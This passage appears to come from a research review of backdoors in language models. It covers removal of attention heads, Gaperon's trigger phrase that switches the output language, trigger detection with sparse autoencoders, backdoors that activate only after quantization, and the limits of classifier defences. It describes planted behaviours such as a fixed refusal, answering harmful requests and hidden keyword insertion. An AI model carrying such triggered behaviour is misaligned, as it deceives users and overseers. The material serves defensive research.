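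| Planted behaviour | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong news category | 100 | 9.68 | 91.94 | 30.65 |
| Fixed refusal | 100 | 69.53 | 100 | 90.62 |
| Answering harmful requests | 75.78 | 3.52 | 78.91 | 54.30 |

The paper's abstract puts the reduction at over 90%, which is true of only two of the six cases.

A gentler edit worked better. Yu and colleagues summed the 32 heads' average outputs on triggered inputs into one vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at a single layer. At the best layer, this lowered attack success on Llama-2-7B to below 5% for all three backdoors. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rates fell to 0%, 25% and 56%. In Llama-2-7B, the vector had the most effect in early and middle layers and almost none after layer 27.

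The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments removed different things. Li and Kim restored the original attention layers, which could still carry information about the trigger to the altered MLPs. Yu and colleagues switched off the heads. A backdoor can depend on attention heads that the attacker hardly changed, just as Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack depended on a clean backbone.

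#### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, shows the path from trigger to output in more detail. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model continue in French when an English prompt ends with a certain three-word Latin phrase. Another phrase makes it continue in German.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) describes the path that earlier work traced for the French trigger in the 8B model. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer converts it into higher scores for French words. That last step resembles what a classifier's head does, but it happens in an MLP just before the output layer.

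Processing the trigger also involves parts of the network that the model uses for ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads most involved in processing Gaperon's triggers with those that normally encode the output language. The number of heads in both groups, divided by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two groups of ten heads with this overlap would share about three to six. Removing all the trigger's heads could therefore damage the model's normal handling of languages.

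Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller targets using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a layer's activations into a few feature directions at a time. They rated each direction by how well it detected the trigger, then switched off the candidate directions to see whether the model stopped changing language. For the French trigger, the best direction at layer 15 detected it perfectly, and switching off the candidates lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. At layer 26, the best direction still detected the trigger well, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms) of 0.87 out of 1, but switching off the candidates lowered the rate by at most 6 points.

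A layer can therefore show a trigger clearly without being a useful place to repair the model. Yu and colleagues' results imply the same, since simple classifiers could recognise triggered prompts with at least 90% accuracy from the first layer onwards, but their vector worked only in some layers. Choosing layers by how clearly they show the trigger, as InverTune does, may therefore be less reliable in language models.

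### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. An attacker can train a model so that it behaves normally at full precision and the backdoor activates only after quantization. In language models, the attack may not need a trigger phrase.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, try to counteract the rounding that activates the backdoor. If $W$ is the original model and $Q(W)$ the quantized one, they compute the difference $\delta = Q(W) - W$, move the original weights the opposite way, and quantize the result:

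$$W' = W - \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. A weight of 0.26 rounds to 0.3, so $\delta$ is 0.04. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the corrected weight is 0.244, which rounds to 0.2. A small correction can reverse the rounding of weights near a midpoint without changing how most others round.

They applied this to Gemma-2B, a Google language model, after an attack that inserted a chosen keyword into its answers. The keyword appeared in 80% to 93% of the quantized model's answers, depending on the type of quantization. Correcting the whole model lowered this to 0.07%, the same as in the full-precision model. Adding random noise to the weights worked equally well for two of the three types of quantization.

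To find out which layers mattered, Yang and colleagues corrected only six of Gemma-2B's 18 blocks at a time:

| Blocks corrected | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Early (1–6) | dropped sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 |
| Middle (7–12) | dropped sharply at an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 |
| Late (13–18) | fell gradually, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ |

They then raised $\alpha$ to as much as 4.0 for the late blocks alone, which gave the strongest suppression. They infer from this that attackers tend to encode the backdoor's decision rule in later layers. The comparison is uneven, because the late blocks received a correction up to ten times as strong as the one that had already worked in the early and middle blocks. The results better support their other conclusion, that the effect is spread across the network, and roughly agree with those of Li and Kim, who had to undo the MLP changes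 in 12 of 32 blocks.

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu and colleagues traced attention heads and had the most control over the backdoor in early and middle layers. But Yang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that backdoors concentrate in middle-to-late layers, particularly in MLPs.

### What has no counterpart in text generation

Some language models act as classifiers. When Yu and colleagues' model names a news category, only the tokens for those categories matter, and their rows in the output layer work like the rows of an ordinary classification head. The arguments about target rows and separability should apply in such cases.

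Last-layer repairs that lower the target class's score don't carry over to free text, because there is no single target class. A refusal can start with many different words, and a planted insult or piece of malicious code consists of tokens the model also needs for ordinary answers. Lowering the scores of those tokens would harm normal text, and the attacker's behaviour could still appear using different words.

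Replacing the output layer with random weights, as Simple-Tuning does with a classifier's head, would also do far more damage in a language model. A defender with 200 clean examples has no examples of many of the 32,000 tokens. If a token never appears as a correct answer, training can only lower its score, so the model would lose much of its vocabulary. In Gemma-2B, the output layer shares its weights with the layer that reads the input tokens, so a defender would have to separate the two layers before changing only one.

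Natural Gradient Fine-tuning uses a Fisher matrix, which would be too large to compute in full for Llama-2-7B's output layer. The layer has 131 million weights, so the full matrix would have about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ entries and take up nearly 70 petabytes. A defender would have to approximate it, and the method's success on small heads doesn't show that an approximation would work here. None of these language-model studies tested training only the output layer by any method.

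Even the attack success rate is harder to interpret for text. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces Yu and colleagues' results on both of their models, then criticises how they count successes. If the attacker's target output is a fixed refusal, a model that refuses in slightly different words counts as repaired, although the user still gets no answer. A model that has become useless on normal prompts can also count as repaired.
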